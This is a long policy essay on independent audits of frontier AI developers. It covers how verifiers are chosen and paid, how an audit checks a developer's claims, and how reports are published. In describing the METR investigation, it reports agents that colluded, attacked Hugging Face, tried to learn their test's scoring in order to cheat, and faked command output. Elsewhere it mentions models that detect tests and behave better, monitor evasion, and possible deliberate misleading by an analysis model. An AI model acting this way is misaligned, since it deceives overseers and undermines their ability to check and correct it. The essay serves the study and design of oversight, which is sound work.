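The researchers introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when auditors began earning bonuses for accuracy, which suggests that the bonuses helped. The researchers argue that the changes depend on one another. An assigned auditor could keep the higher fee and invent the numbers if nobody repeated the readings, and auditors who weren't randomly assigned would still gain from a reputation for leniency.

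Gujarat later adopted only part of the package. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), from the organisation that supported the experiment, says random assignment and fixed fees began statewide in January 2015. But by 2019 officials were still only reading the audit reports, and nobody was repeating measurements at the plants. The 80% figure comes from the full package and may not hold for the weaker version. Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered the system but didn't change their rules. In 2025 the national government issued audit rules that include random selection, according to Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*.

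### What carries over to AI

The most useful finding for AI is that the same firms behaved differently under different incentives. A recognition scheme that tests only competence could therefore admit verifiers who can find a breach but have an incentive not to report it.

Random assignment would be weaker in AI because there are few verifiers. The Gujarat experiment drew on 42 audit firms in its first year. If only three verifiers are qualified to examine frontier developers, Quillon has a one-in-three chance of getting its favourite, and every verifier will probably be assigned to every developer again soon. A developer could still reward a lenient verifier with consulting work. Verifiers also need time to learn how each company trains and tests its models. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where this learning takes a long time. They add that auditors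 in a concentrated market have more reputation to lose, but that recent American history suggests this isn't enough to keep them honest.

The other difficulty is that two competent verifiers may disagree about whether Quillon's safeguards are adequate, whereas two laboratories that sample the same chimney should get similar numbers. Paying verifiers for accuracy on such judgements would reward them for guessing what the second team thinks. But repeat checks would work for plain facts such as test dates. Suppose Larkfield confirms 50 such facts and is wrong about five. If officials recheck ten at random, they have a 69% chance of picking at least one of the five. They would need Quillon's own records as well as Larkfield's files, because Larkfield might have copied a false date in good faith.

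### Choosing and paying verifiers

| Arrangement | Pressure it reduces | Pressure or problem that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The developer chooses the verifier and pays market rates, with no payment tied to the result (SB 813) | Bonuses for clean findings | The developer can drop a strict verifier |
| Developers pay a levy into a common fund | Dependence on one company's money | A verifier still wants to please whoever chooses it |
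| An authority assigns the verifier | Shopping for a lenient verifier | Hope of other work or a job; errors or favouritism by the authority |
| A public body verifies | The need to win clients | Political pressure; difficulty in keeping staff |
| Verifiers rotate | Long and comfortable relationships | Loss of knowledge; the need to win the next client |
| Staff observe cooling-off periods | Hope of a job with the developer | Fewer experts available |

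SB 813's rule on market rates works only if those rates cover the cost of proper work. In Gujarat the market rate was well below the cost of taking the readings, so a regulator that saw only the price would have had no reason to object. It would help if verifiers also had to disclose how many hours they spent and on what.

Professions in which clients pay the firms that check them often limit how much of a firm's income may come from one client, typically to 10% or 15%. Brundage and colleagues doubt that AI auditors could meet such limits because there are so few frontier developers. A verifier with equal fees from every client would need at least seven clients to keep each one below 15%, and the Illinois law may not cover that many developers. Long contracts are probably more practical. If Quillon had to keep Larkfield for three years, and could dismiss it only for reasons the authority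 published, an honest report in the first year would cost Larkfield much less.

If assessors are paid from a common fund, the companies they check don't pay them directly. Koivula and Tlaie propose a fund run by an independent nonprofit, partly because competitors that pool money may otherwise face antitrust problems. The fund would set criteria for assessors, such as a record of testing models and strong internal security. If contributions are voluntary, a company that dislikes the results can stop paying. New York and Illinois already charge large developers for the cost of administering their AI laws, and a legislature could add the cost of audits to those charges.

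Insurers could pay auditors instead. Brundage and colleagues see insurers as natural clients for auditors because insurers lose money if they misjudge a risk. But an insurer only cares about losses it has agreed to cover. If Quillon's policy pays at most $100 million, its insurer has little reason to spend more on preventing a disaster that would cost $50 billion.

An authority can assign auditors even for complicated work, as South Korea's does. Under a reform first applied in 2020, a listed company that has chosen its own financial auditor for six years must accept the regulator's choice for the next three. Companies have complained about higher fees. An authority for AI could choose at random from the verifiers that are qualified for the task and have no conflict of interest.

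A public verifier doesn't depend on clients, but a government that uses Quillon's model in its own defence ministry has an interest in a favourable report. India's new rules let an official's findings override those of a private auditor. Law and Other Things objects that this replaces one opaque decision-maker with another, and doesn't remove suspicions of bias where the government owns the company. Officials who override a verifier should at least have to publish their reasons.

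Rotating verifiers does little by itself. Gujarat limited auditors to three years at a plant, but they still misreported because they needed the next plant to hire them. American legislators considered compulsory rotation of audit firms after Enron but didn't adopt it, although three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour. Rotation is more useful if an authority chooses the next verifier, who then has no reason to protect the previous one.

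Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods, which are standard in finance, for auditors who join a developer and for a developer's staff who become auditors. They also want lead auditors to hold no direct stake in the company, and everyone else on the team to disclose any they hold. If a long wait would exclude too many experts, they would let recent employees answer narrow technical questions as subcontractors but not lead the audit.

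None of these arrangements stops a developer from withholding records. To prevent that, verifiers need a legal right of access, and the law can set some of the terms of that access. Under the EU's Code of Practice, for instance, developers of the riskiest models need to give outside evaluators free access for testing, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026).

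### The clearinghouse proposal

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, published by the Federation of American Scientists in September 2026, is the most detailed American plan for separating developers from their verifiers. Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh want Congress to create a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors against minimum standards and oversee them directly. Developers that opted in would pay fees to fund the auditors, and the clearinghouse would assign auditors to companies.

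Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer this to direct checks by a government agency because they think recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and less able to use their expertise. But the clearinghouse would also be federal, so political pressure could reach it too. They leave it to Congress to ensure that agencies can still oversee the private auditors.

The opt-in fee is the weakest part. Quillon could join while it expected good results and leave after a bad one, and so regain much of the leverage that neutral assignment removes. A long notice period would help. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to retain verifiers, and Congress could also let the clearinghouse assign them.

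When one body controls accreditation, money and assignments, the companies it oversees also have a lot to gain from capturing it, or bringing it under their influence. A September 2026 paper from the Center for Democracy & Technology, which Bogen co-wrote, warns of capture and of "regulatory moats", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). A regulatory moat is a rule that established companies can easily afford to follow but smaller rivals can't. A flat audit fee of $2 million would be 0.1% of Quillon's revenue but 4% of the revenue of a developer that earned $50 million. Setting fees in proportion to revenue would avoid this, and keeping developers' employees off the clearinghouse's board would make capture harder.

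OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, and Anthropic and Microsoft have suggested similar ideas. Their support is a good reason to look closely at who would write the criteria, though it doesn't make the proposals bad. The centre's paper also notes that industry proposals mostly deal with catastrophic risk, which may leave out harm to civil rights. A clearinghouse based on these proposals might accredit nobody to check whether a model discriminates. Bogen also argues that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". The Gujarat results support her, since the plants that cleaned up most faced the harshest penalties.

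### Developers' objections

Developers can object that an assigned verifier might pass on confidential information, since it could examine Quillon one month and its closest competitor the next. Financial auditors already work for competitors under confidentiality rules, and Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material on site to only a few members of the verifier's team. Quillon should also be able to reject a verifier, but only for a specific conflict of interest. If only three verifiers are available, a company that can reject two without giving reasons can in effect choose its own verifier.

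Security is a more serious concern, because every outsider with access gives thieves another target. Much of a compliance audit carries little risk, because Larkfield can compare a test log with a version history on Quillon's own computers, without a copy of the model's weights. Tests that examine a model's internal workings require deeper access and carry more risk. An authority that assigns verifiers should test their security before assigning them, since Quillon can no longer avoid a careless one by hiring someone else.

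Duflo and colleagues estimated that the Gujarat reforms cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, but they call the figures far from definitive. Nobody can put a comparable dollar value on a slightly lower chance of an AI catastrophe. Paying verifiers through a fund mainly changes how the money reaches them. Repeat checks do add costs, as does any release that Quillon delays while it waits for an assigned verifier.

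The shortage of experts is the hardest objection to answer. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialised evaluation organisations had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 employees, and Apollo Research about 15 to 20. Assigning verifiers to developers doesn't increase the number of audits, but strict rules on shareholdings and past employment reduce the number of people who can do them. Large accounting firms could lead some audits and bring in specialists for the technical work. If that still leaves too few verifiers to assign at random, an authority can let developers choose their own verifiers but require long contracts, publish the reasons for any dismissal and inspect the verifiers' files.

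## Checking a report, step by step

Even a competent verifier with nothing to gain from a kind verdict has to turn a few pages that call the risk low into questions with definite answers. If Larkfield gets the job of checking Quillon's report, the work has seven steps:

1. Fix the standard, the period and the parts of the company to examine.
2. Break the report into claims that evidence could prove false.
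3. Secure access to records, staff and models.
4. Gather evidence and test each claim.
5. Decide which deviations are material, meaning serious enough to change what a reader would do.
6. State a conclusion and how much confidence it deserves.
7. Come back to see whether the company has made the repairs.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) gives the most practical advice on these steps. It is for developers that volunteer for a review of whether they follow their own framework, and it organises the choices around six questions.

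| Question | Minimalist answer | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | One of the Big Four accounting firms | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and experts in each subject |
| What evidence do they see? | Documents on how the company governs itself | Also internal procedures and staff interviews | Also daily operations and technical systems |
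| How do they judge compliance? | Against the framework's own wording | Against a short list of specific controls | Against a full list of controls |
| What do outsiders learn? | That a review took place | The overall result; key parties get a summary | A summary; key parties get the details |
| What happens after a breach? | No delay to the company's plans | Some actions wait until a few key areas comply | Some actions wait until all key areas comply |
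| When? | Whenever the company likes | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

Quillon would probably pass a minimalist review. An accountant who read the organisation chart and the board minutes would correctly conclude that Quillon has a test team and that the directors have discussed the team's work.

### Turning promises into claims

Larkfield and whoever commissions the check must first agree on what Larkfield is judging. Homewood and colleagues separate a compliance review, which asks whether a company follows its framework, from an adequacy review, which asks whether the framework and its implementation are good enough to control the risk. If the contract mentions only "an audit of Quillon's safety practices", readers may assume Larkfield did both.

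The scope also has to include the right models. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers run many versions at once, including research models and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor who assesses the public product correctly can still miss a more dangerous system that only employees use.

Suppose Quillon's report states, "We assessed every model before internal use." Nobody can test that sentence until someone has defined its terms:

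- **Model.** If this means a named release, Quillon had one and tested it. If it means any version with changed weights, the six extra weeks of training produced an untested model.
- **Assessed.** The team might have run the full test, run a shortened one or reread the results of an old one.
- **Before.** Larkfield needs the time when the test ended and the time when staff first used the version.
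- **Internal use.** Quillon's framework speaks of wide use, which could start at ten engineers or at 500.

Larkfield should write its definitions down before it opens any records, because afterwards everyone will know which definition Quillon needs. If the framework allows two readings, Larkfield can report the result under each.

Homewood and colleagues suggest breaking promises down further into controls, specific measures that a reviewer can mark as present or absent. At Quillon, one control might be that the release system blocks any version without a test record, and another that a named manager approves every exception. The reviewer then tests a random set of controls for each promise. Controls help explain why a breach happened and whether it is likely to happen again. But a company can have every control in place and still break its promise, for example if the manager approves exceptions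 without reading them. Larkfield should therefore also check what happened to actual models.

Another method grades each of the company's processes on a five-level maturity scale, where level three is usually the target. The grades may help a company improve, but an attorney general can't do much with a finding that Quillon's testing is at level two.

Some promises can't be tested. Homewood and colleagues quote Anthropic as writing that it "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions. Anthropic would comply whether or not it asked any experts. A verifier should list such promises separately, since counting them as kept would make the company's record look better than it is.

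### Getting to the evidence

Homewood and colleagues sort evidence into four tiers. At Quillon, each would bring Larkfield closer to the skipped test:

- Structural evidence, such as organisation charts and board minutes, shows that a test team exists.
- Procedural evidence, such as internal reports and approval emails, shows that the team ran a test in March and found nothing.
- Operational evidence comes from interviews and from watching people work. An engineer might mention the six weeks of extra training.
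- Technical evidence, such as system logs and test results, shows that the version in use isn't the version the team tested.

The later tiers cost more and expose more secrets. Larkfield needs the right to ask for technical evidence on any claim, though it doesn't need that evidence for every claim. If a company refuses without good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assume the evidence would have counted against it, with a fair process for settling disputes.

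Few firms can handle all four tiers, so Homewood and colleagues suggest pairing an accounting firm with AI specialists. Buck distinguishes generating facts, for instance by testing a model, from analysing existing evidence. He doubts that one organisation should do both, because the skills seem so different, and he expects companies to supply most of the facts. If he is right, a verifier adds much of its value by checking some of those facts itself.

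The Frontier Model Forum describes three ways for an outsider to confirm a developer's assessment, although its guidance doesn't cover regulatory compliance. Larkfield could repeat Quillon's test (replication), but if the test is badly designed, a faithful repeat will give the same misleading answer. It could check whether the test really measures a model's ability to evade monitoring (a methodology review), but this won't reveal mistakes made while running the test. Or it could examine whether the conclusion that risk is low follows from the results (a holistic review), but this relies on documents that may describe how a safeguard should work rather than how it actually works.

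Interviews can fill some of these gaps, but staff may hold back. Homewood and colleagues mention fear of retaliation, doubts that speaking up will change anything, and pay that depends on the company's success. But employees sometimes tell reviewers things they haven't told senior management. Larkfield should choose whom to interview and talk to them without their managers present. At Quillon, it would want to interview the engineers who continued the training as well as the head of the test team.

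### How many decisions to check

Larkfield should take its list of models from the release system's records rather than from the test team, because a list of tests would omit any model that nobody tested. It should also compare those records with records of computing power, in case someone bypassed the release system. Suppose these show that staff began using 200 versions during the year, many of them small variations on one model. A short program can check all 200 by comparing the digital fingerprint of each version's weights with the fingerprints in the test log, and would find the version that Quillon never tested.

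The program can't check whether the other 199 test records are honest and complete. Someone has to read the logs, check how many attempts the team made and see whether anyone acted on the results. This takes time, so Larkfield would normally draw a random sample. If 5% of a developer's decisions broke the rule, a sample of 20 would have a 64% chance of including at least one breach (1 − 0.95^20).

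| Breaches in the records | Chance that a sample of 20 finds at least one | Chance that a sample of 59 finds at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of decisions | 64% | 95% |
| 5% of decisions, but the verifier recognises only 70% of the breaches it looks at | 51% | 88% |
| One decision in 200 | 10% | 30% |

The first two rows assume a very long list of decisions, and the chances of finding a breach are slightly better with only 200. The last row matters most for rare but dangerous breaches, because even the larger sample would miss a single breach 70% of the time. A clean sample of 59 supports the claim that fewer than about 5% of decisions broke the rule, but it can't show that every decision followed it.

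Larkfield can improve its chances of finding breaches by adding high-stakes decisions to the random sample, such as those about the most capable versions, made under deadline pressure, or involving an exception approved by a manager. It should still report the results of the random sample separately, since a hand-picked group is a poor guide to how common breaches are.

### Which deviations matter

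Illinois will require auditors to describe each deviation and to say whether the developer substantially complied. So Larkfield must report a test that finished an hour late, but it can still find that the developer substantially complied. To judge how serious the skipped test was, Larkfield would ask what danger the test guards against, how long staff used the untested version, whether the same gap in the procedure could leave other versions untested, and whether anyone hid the problem.

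It should also run the test on the version in use. If the model can evade the monitoring software, Quillon has an urgent problem. If it can't, the danger was probably small, but Quillon didn't know that when staff began using the model, so the procedure that allowed them to use it is still a concern.

METR has used a three-level scale to rate issues in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the main conclusion. A significant issue creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim but does not undermine the main conclusion, and a critical issue is likely to affect that conclusion. METR designed this scale for arguments about risk, so a compliance audit would also need a way to mark violations of the law that did no harm.

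### How much confidence a conclusion deserves

Brundage and colleagues want every audit to have an assurance level, from AAL-1 to AAL-4. Their cost estimates are rough, and several co-authors work for organisations that assess AI developers.

| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor sees | What it can find | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of a model, through an ordinary connection; some internal documents | Dangers that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
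| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of training and test logs, records of decisions, staff in several departments | Negligence; selective use of good results; broken procedures in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, with the right to examine anything | Most concealment and large undisclosed training runs | Deception that also corrupts the monitoring |
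| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records and hardware, with short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, even on a small scale | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only AAL-1 was achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-2026 if companies invested in it. They expected the two highest levels no earlier than 2027. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

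An AAL-1 audit would probably miss Quillon's breach, because auditors at that level accept most of what the company tells them without checking it. At AAL-2, they compare the models they examine with the ones in use, so they would find the mismatch. A legislature that wants audits to show whether companies keep their promises should ask for at least AAL-2. At $1 million, such an audit would cost Quillon 0.05% of its revenue.

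The conclusion should tell readers what the level means in the particular case. Larkfield could write that Quillon put 200 versions into internal use between January and December and had a test record for 199 of them. Larkfield would add that it read 59 of those records, chosen at random, and found no false ones. It would also say that it relied on Quillon's release and computing records for the list of versions, and that it didn't examine security against theft, so readers concerned about stolen weights would know to look elsewhere.

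### Checking the repairs

Quillon might promise that the release system will block untested versions from now on. Larkfield should come back and try to release one. It should also ask whether the new block covers small variations and emergency releases, since a fix that covers only the version in the audit report leaves the procedure as weak as before.

A reviewer may finish before the company has corrected its report. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR dropped one significant and one minor issue because it expected Anthropic to revise the report. An appendix explains the change, so readers can see what METR originally found. But a reviewer that drops an issue because it expects a fix is again relying on the company's word. METR (2026) used a better safeguard after an earlier review, when it promised to publish an update if Anthropic's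 final text differed in any way that materially affected METR's opinions.

Larkfield could use two dates, one for the original finding and one for when it confirmed the repair. Developers would get credit for fixing problems quickly, and the breach would stay on the record.

### The Hugging Face investigation

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed published account of outsiders working inside a developer. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee on contract to METR spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including what the agents did, how they reasoned, and whether they worked together or concealed their actions. OpenAI set the period the investigation covered, June 26 to July 13.

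The team received a copy of the message board that the agents had used without permission and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning. It also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how their test was scored so that they could cheat.

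METR checked whether its evidence was complete much as Larkfield should check Quillon's list of models. It picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. The results suggested that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the board, although parts of many transcripts were missing. The investigators had started with only about 285 transcripts. After they told OpenAI what their evidence lacked, OpenAI invited them back and supplied the larger set, so a verifier clearly benefits from listing the gaps before it finishes.

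In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had also faked the output of some commands. METR found only small and obvious cases but warned that it could have missed more skilful ones. An auditor may therefore have to ask whether the model itself has altered the logs, even if everyone at the company is honest.

Nobody could have read all this material in six days, so METR gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The model made mistakes, including missing a large amount of data for a draft chart, and METR couldn't rule out that it had misled them on purpose. Using another developer's model would have reduced this risk, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's system read its transcripts.

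METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models. Brundage and colleagues estimate that some entire AAL-1 audits would cost that much, and the credits did not cover salaries. A firm like Larkfield would struggle to do such work unless the developer or a common fund paid for the computing.

The investigation's main weakness as a test of compliance is its narrow scope. It didn't cover whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had broken into OpenAI's own systems or whether the planned repairs were adequate. It also didn't examine whether OpenAI had kept the promises in its safety framework. METR says that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction, but that it stands by its conclusions. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation, including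 of how training produced the behaviour, could take weeks or months.

### Reviews of developers' risk reports

Outsiders have also checked several reports in which developers argue that their models are safe enough. In October 2025 METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts. Buck also lists Redwood Research's review of how OpenAI trained models' written reasoning, and an outside review of Google DeepMind's case that a model was incapable of scheming.

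METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on the model Claude Opus 4.6, shows what reviewers can learn when a developer gives them more than the published report. Anthropic supplied the unredacted report and answered more than two dozen questions. METR divided Anthropic's argument into claims. For each claim, it assessed the quality of the reasoning and the adequacy of the information, and judged whether it agreed. METR learned, for example, of a problem that readers of the published report could not have known to ask about. An automated scan for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power had failed on 4% of the tasks. Anthropic's staff had then looked at those tasks themselves, which reassured METR.

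METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from sabotage by the model was very low but not negligible. METR was more confident in this because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. A regulator who must decide before release won't have that evidence.

METR's May 2026 review of the section on automated research found that a correct conclusion can rest on poor evidence. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't replace an entry-level researcher. The lowest probability they could choose was "less than 50%", so an employee who saw a 40% chance of the model doing so would have counted as supporting the claim. Five had at first given other answers, and Anthropic followed up with them. Its report then said that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never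 directly answered the question. An outsider can find this kind of error only by comparing the published sentence with the original answers.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and the lack of credible reports that the publicly available model could automate such research. A pass-or-fail verdict would have either hidden the weak survey or suggested a danger that METR didn't see. Anthropic had the right to veto the review's publication but didn't use it, and METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto.

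Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the *Frontier Risk Report* concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on their own without people's knowledge. According to Buck, METR deliberately made it very hard to compare the companies. That probably encouraged them to take part, but it also limits how far an enforcer could use the findings against any one of them.

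None of these reviews checked whether a developer had kept all the promises in its framework over a year. Anthropic and the technology company G42 had committed to commissioning compliance reviews by May 2025, according to Homewood and colleagues. The published work shows that outsiders can find errors in confidential evidence, but not yet how well they can audit a company's overall compliance.

### What a clean finding leaves open

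A developer can stay compliant by weakening its promises, so anyone who orders only a compliance review should at least ask the verifier to report changes to the framework since the last review. An adequacy review assesses whether the framework is strong enough, which depends partly on how much risk the public should accept.

Larkfield can also confirm that a test took place without knowing whether the test works. The Frontier Model Forum notes that small changes in a question's wording can alter a model's results surprisingly often. Even careful developers make mistakes. Anthropic told METR privately that there were methodological problems with an experiment on whether its model could complete a hidden task without attracting attention. It said the model was probably worse at this than it had reported. METR became slightly less worried about that ability but thought it more likely that other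 experiments also contained errors.

A harder problem is that a model may detect a test and behave better than usual. METR's main disagreement with Anthropic's sabotage report was that Anthropic hadn't studied this possibility deeply enough. If Quillon's model can detect that it is being tested, a perfectly timed test with a perfect log may still reveal little about its behaviour at other times. Larkfield could compare the test results with records of the model's behaviour when employees use it for real work, but a model that acts as if it is always monitored might behave well there too.

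Findings also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, when a company retrains a model, gives it new tools or relaxes a filter. METR began its review of the automated research section on March 6, 2026 and finished in late April. The review doesn't apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a newer and more capable Anthropic model.

Yearly audits can't keep up with individual models at Quillon, where staff start using 200 new versions a year, roughly one every other day. Brundage and colleagues suggest deep reviews of slow-changing matters, such as governance, once or twice a year, extra reviews after major releases or incidents, and continuous automated checks of whatever changes fastest. Larkfield would best use its yearly visit to examine the release system, while a program compares every new version with the test log. Larkfield's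 conclusion about the release system should lapse as soon as Quillon changes that system or lets someone bypass it.

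## Publishing reports and findings

When Larkfield finishes its audit, it gives the report to Quillon, the company that skipped the test. Under the Illinois law, Quillon redacts the report, writes a summary of the findings and posts both on its own website, so it controls most of what anyone else will read about the skipped test. If Quillon receives the report on March 1, 2028, it has until March 31 to post both documents.

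### Why it matters who publishes

A company can change its web pages whenever it likes. In January 2024 OpenAI removed an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy, and many people learned of the change only because The Intercept reported it. A company can also publish late or not at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but published a model card, its equivalent of a system card, about three weeks later. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model.

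California now requires a transparency report by the day a frontier model is released, so a three-week delay would be a violation. Its law is weaker on edits. Developers must publish material changes to their frameworks, but they initially decide which changes are material, and none of the three state acts requires them to keep the old text online. If Quillon in May dropped its promise to test models before internal use, a customer who wanted to read the March version would need to have saved a copy.

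Medicine has an official register that deals with these problems. US law requires the sponsors of many drug and device trials to enter them on ClinicalTrials.gov, a government website, soon after the trial starts. The site keeps earlier versions of each entry, so readers can compare a trial's original aims with what its sponsor later reported. Because sponsors enter trials before they have results, readers can also see when results are missing. In 2020 Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre checked 4,209 trials whose results were due and found that 41% had reported by the legal deadline and 64% had reported at all. The register didn't make every sponsor report, but nobody could have calculated these figures from the sponsors' own websites.

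New York and Illinois will publish lists of filers. These lists are the start of a register, but they don't show whether a company has posted its framework or, in Illinois, its audit report.

### What the laws make public

| Rules | What the public gets | What an authority gets | Who redacts the public version |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Framework; transparency reports | Incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use, in confidence | Developer |
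| New York, from 2027 | Framework; transparency reports | The same as in California | Developer |
| Illinois, framework and audit from 2028 | Framework; transparency reports; audit summary and redacted audit report | The same as in California, plus the redacted audit report | Developer |
| EU Code of Practice | Summaries of the framework and model report, where necessary | Full framework and model report | Developer |
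| EU Digital Services Act | Audit report, the platform's response and its risk assessment, with some information removed | Complete versions, with reasons for the removals | Platform |

The American acts leave the form of the documents largely to developers. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, California's legislators wanted reporting to be "standardized, and objective", but their act contains no template. New York requires somewhat more, since a framework there must describe the developer's practices "in detail". According to a comparison by Latham & Watkins, Illinois goes further and requires large developers to make the risk summaries in their transparency reports machine-readable. A researcher could then write a program that lists every model no outsider had evaluated. But the Illinois act doesn't define the fields, so developers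 could use incompatible formats.

The public will learn little about incidents. Officials must produce yearly reports with anonymous, aggregated information, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. If a handful of developers have three incidents between them, officials may have to omit nearly everything to keep the companies anonymous. An insurer would learn that three incidents had happened but not whether its client was responsible.

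New York's confidential filings may be less protected from disclosure than legislators intended. In the New York State Senate's text, the exemption from public records requests for internal-risk reports refers to section 1421, but the duty to file the summaries is in section 1422. This is probably a drafting error, and a court might well read the exemption as intended, but the office should expect someone to challenge it.

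The EU's Code of Practice gives officials more information and the public less. Its safety chapter applies only to what the European Commission calls the "small number of providers of the most advanced models". These developers need to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only to the extent necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards, and they needn't publish a summary for a model that is at least as safe as a suitable earlier one. Europeans can also read whatever a developer posts to comply with California's law. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that one state's disclosure rules can similarly have effects across the United States. It adds that nobody knows yet whether the Illinois audit reports will affect companies that build products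 on the audited models.

### Redacting an audit report

New York and Illinois allow developers the same redactions for trade secrets and security as California, and none of the three states requires an official to approve them. Suppose Larkfield writes that Quillon "began internal use of version 4.2 on April 20 without repeating the monitoring-evasion test of March 9". Quillon might publish that it "began internal use of [redacted] without repeating [redacted]" and explain that it had removed product and security details. Readers would learn of a deviation, but not that the skipped test was about a model's ability to evade its monitors.

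Illinois's attorney general has no explicit right to the unredacted report and might see only the redacted version. He would then have to judge whether a redaction was necessary without knowing what had been removed, and what he could read might give him no reason to open an investigation.

The summary has a similar weakness, because the Illinois General Assembly's text doesn't require the lead auditor, who signs the full report, to approve the developer's summary or redactions. The ban on misleading statements covers what Quillon writes about its compliance with its framework, which gives it a reason to be careful. Requiring Larkfield to add a sentence stating whether the public version fairly represents the full report would be better still.

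A confidentiality agreement with an outside assessor can hide more than redactions do. New York doesn't require outside assessments, and a developer that commissions one must describe the extent of the outsiders' involvement but doesn't have to give the state their report. In *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, Josephine Schwab argues that the state should require assessments and stop developers from using confidentiality agreements to keep the findings from regulators. Adopting only the second proposal could discourage voluntary assessments, since a developer could avoid the risk of an embarrassing report by not commissioning one.

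### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The closest working precedent for Illinois is the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires a yearly independent audit of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each company chooses and pays its auditor. The auditor may not sell the company related services in the year before or after the audit, charge a fee that depends on the result, or audit the same company for more than ten years in a row.

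The auditor's conclusion on each duty is positive, positive with comments, or negative, and a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. If the opinion isn't fully positive, the auditor recommends improvements. The platform then has a month to adopt a report that explains how it will make them, or why it won't and what it will do instead. It sends complete versions of both reports to the Commission and its national regulator, and must publish both reports within three months of receiving the audit.

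Platforms published the first round of audit reports around the end of November 2024 and the second a year later. Many platforms' reports included negative conclusions, but adding these up would be of little use because platforms have different duties and auditors divide them up differently. The detailed rules require platforms to give auditors the benchmarks the platforms use to judge their own compliance. A platform with lax benchmarks may therefore get a better result than a stricter one, much as an AI developer can do well by promising little. Some auditors declined to reach conclusions on duties that the Commission was already investigating, so their reports gave the least information about the most disputed conduct.

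Any penalty is hard to trace to these audits. By the end of April 2024 the Commission had opened formal proceedings against X, TikTok, AliExpress and Meta, months before the first audits were due. Its first fine under the act, €120 million against X in December 2025, came from the investigation it had opened in December 2023 and concerned X's blue checkmarks, its advertising register and researchers' access to data. Officials can use audits as evidence and to decide what to ask, but a negative opinion has no automatic consequence, and the Commission still has to prove its case.

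Two requirements would nevertheless improve the Illinois law without adding much burden. A developer would have to send the state its full audit report, with reasons for each proposed redaction, and publish a response to the auditor's recommendations. The European timetable is less worth copying. The first audits covered conduct from late August 2023, so some events were 15 months old when the public read about them. In that time, staff at Quillon would have started using about 250 newer versions of the model.

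### What should stay secret

Publishing reports has drawbacks, and some of them are greater for AI than for most industries. A full audit report might show competitors how Quillon trains its models and show attackers where its safeguards are weak. Tests for dangerous biological knowledge may contain hazardous information themselves. Publishing test questions can also spoil the test, because developers may train later models on the answers, deliberately or by accident. Engineers may also stop writing frankly if they expect the public to read what they write.

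The usual answer is layered disclosure, where different readers see different amounts of detail. For Quillon's skipped test, it might work like this:

- The public learns that Quillon put a version into wide internal use without a required test, what kind of risk the test covers, how long the breach lasted and whether the version passed later.
- The receiving authority and the attorney general get the full audit report, with reasons for everything removed from the public version.
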